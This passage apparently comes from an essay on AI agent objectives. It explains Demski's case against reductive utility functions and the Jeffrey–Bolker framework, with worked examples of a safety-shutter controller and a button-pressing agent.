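All these proposals involve finding a function that assigns a value to the state of the world or to what the agent would observe in it. Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a rational agent doesn't need a function that assigns values to complete states. Demski is criticising "reductive utility", the view that a utility function takes a full physical description of the world and computes its value. Such a function would have to recognise beauty or consciousness in an arrangement of particles, which is a demanding requirement for an agent that thinks in terms of objects such as tables and chairs.

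Demski's alternative uses the Jeffrey–Bolker version of expected utility theory, which the philosopher Broome calls "radically different" from the better-known version by Savage. It assigns probabilities and values directly to events, meaning things that the agent can have beliefs about. If two events X and Y can't both happen, their values must satisfy

U(X or Y) = [P(X)·U(X) + P(Y)·U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

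As before, a part has a value of 1 and an injury has a value of −100, so starting with a hand inside has a value of −99 and starting with no hand inside has a value of 1. After one "clear" reading, the probabilities of these two events are 0.564% and 99.436%, so starting has an overall value of 0.436. The controller could divide each event further, by the operator's name or the room temperature, but it doesn't need a complete description of the world, and the theory doesn't assume that one exists.

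This allows preferences that no computable function of complete worlds can express. In Demski's example, an agent gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and loses 10 if it never does. No finite record can show that the agent will never press the button, so a program that searches a complete history for a press would run forever if there were none. The agent can still update its probability that it will never press the button. Suppose this probability starts at 50%, and the other 50% is spread over the possible days of the first press, with each day getting half as much as the day before. The agent's expected score is 0 at first, −3.3 after one day without a press and −7.8 after three.

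This works only if the agent can compute the probabilities. If the agent presses when a randomly chosen computer program halts, and never otherwise, no algorithm can compute the probability that the agent will ever press. The framework also doesn't specify which events an agent should have beliefs about, or how it should revise their values when its concepts change, so it at most begins to answer the problem of changing models.

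An agent of Demski's kind that prefers no hand to be inside has no more reason to close the shutter than an agent with an objective over states. Unlike an agent with instrumental rewards, it can also care whether a hand or a rag is inside when no observation could reveal which. But its choice then depends on its prior, and a controller that gives too low a probability to a hand being inside will keep crushing hands.
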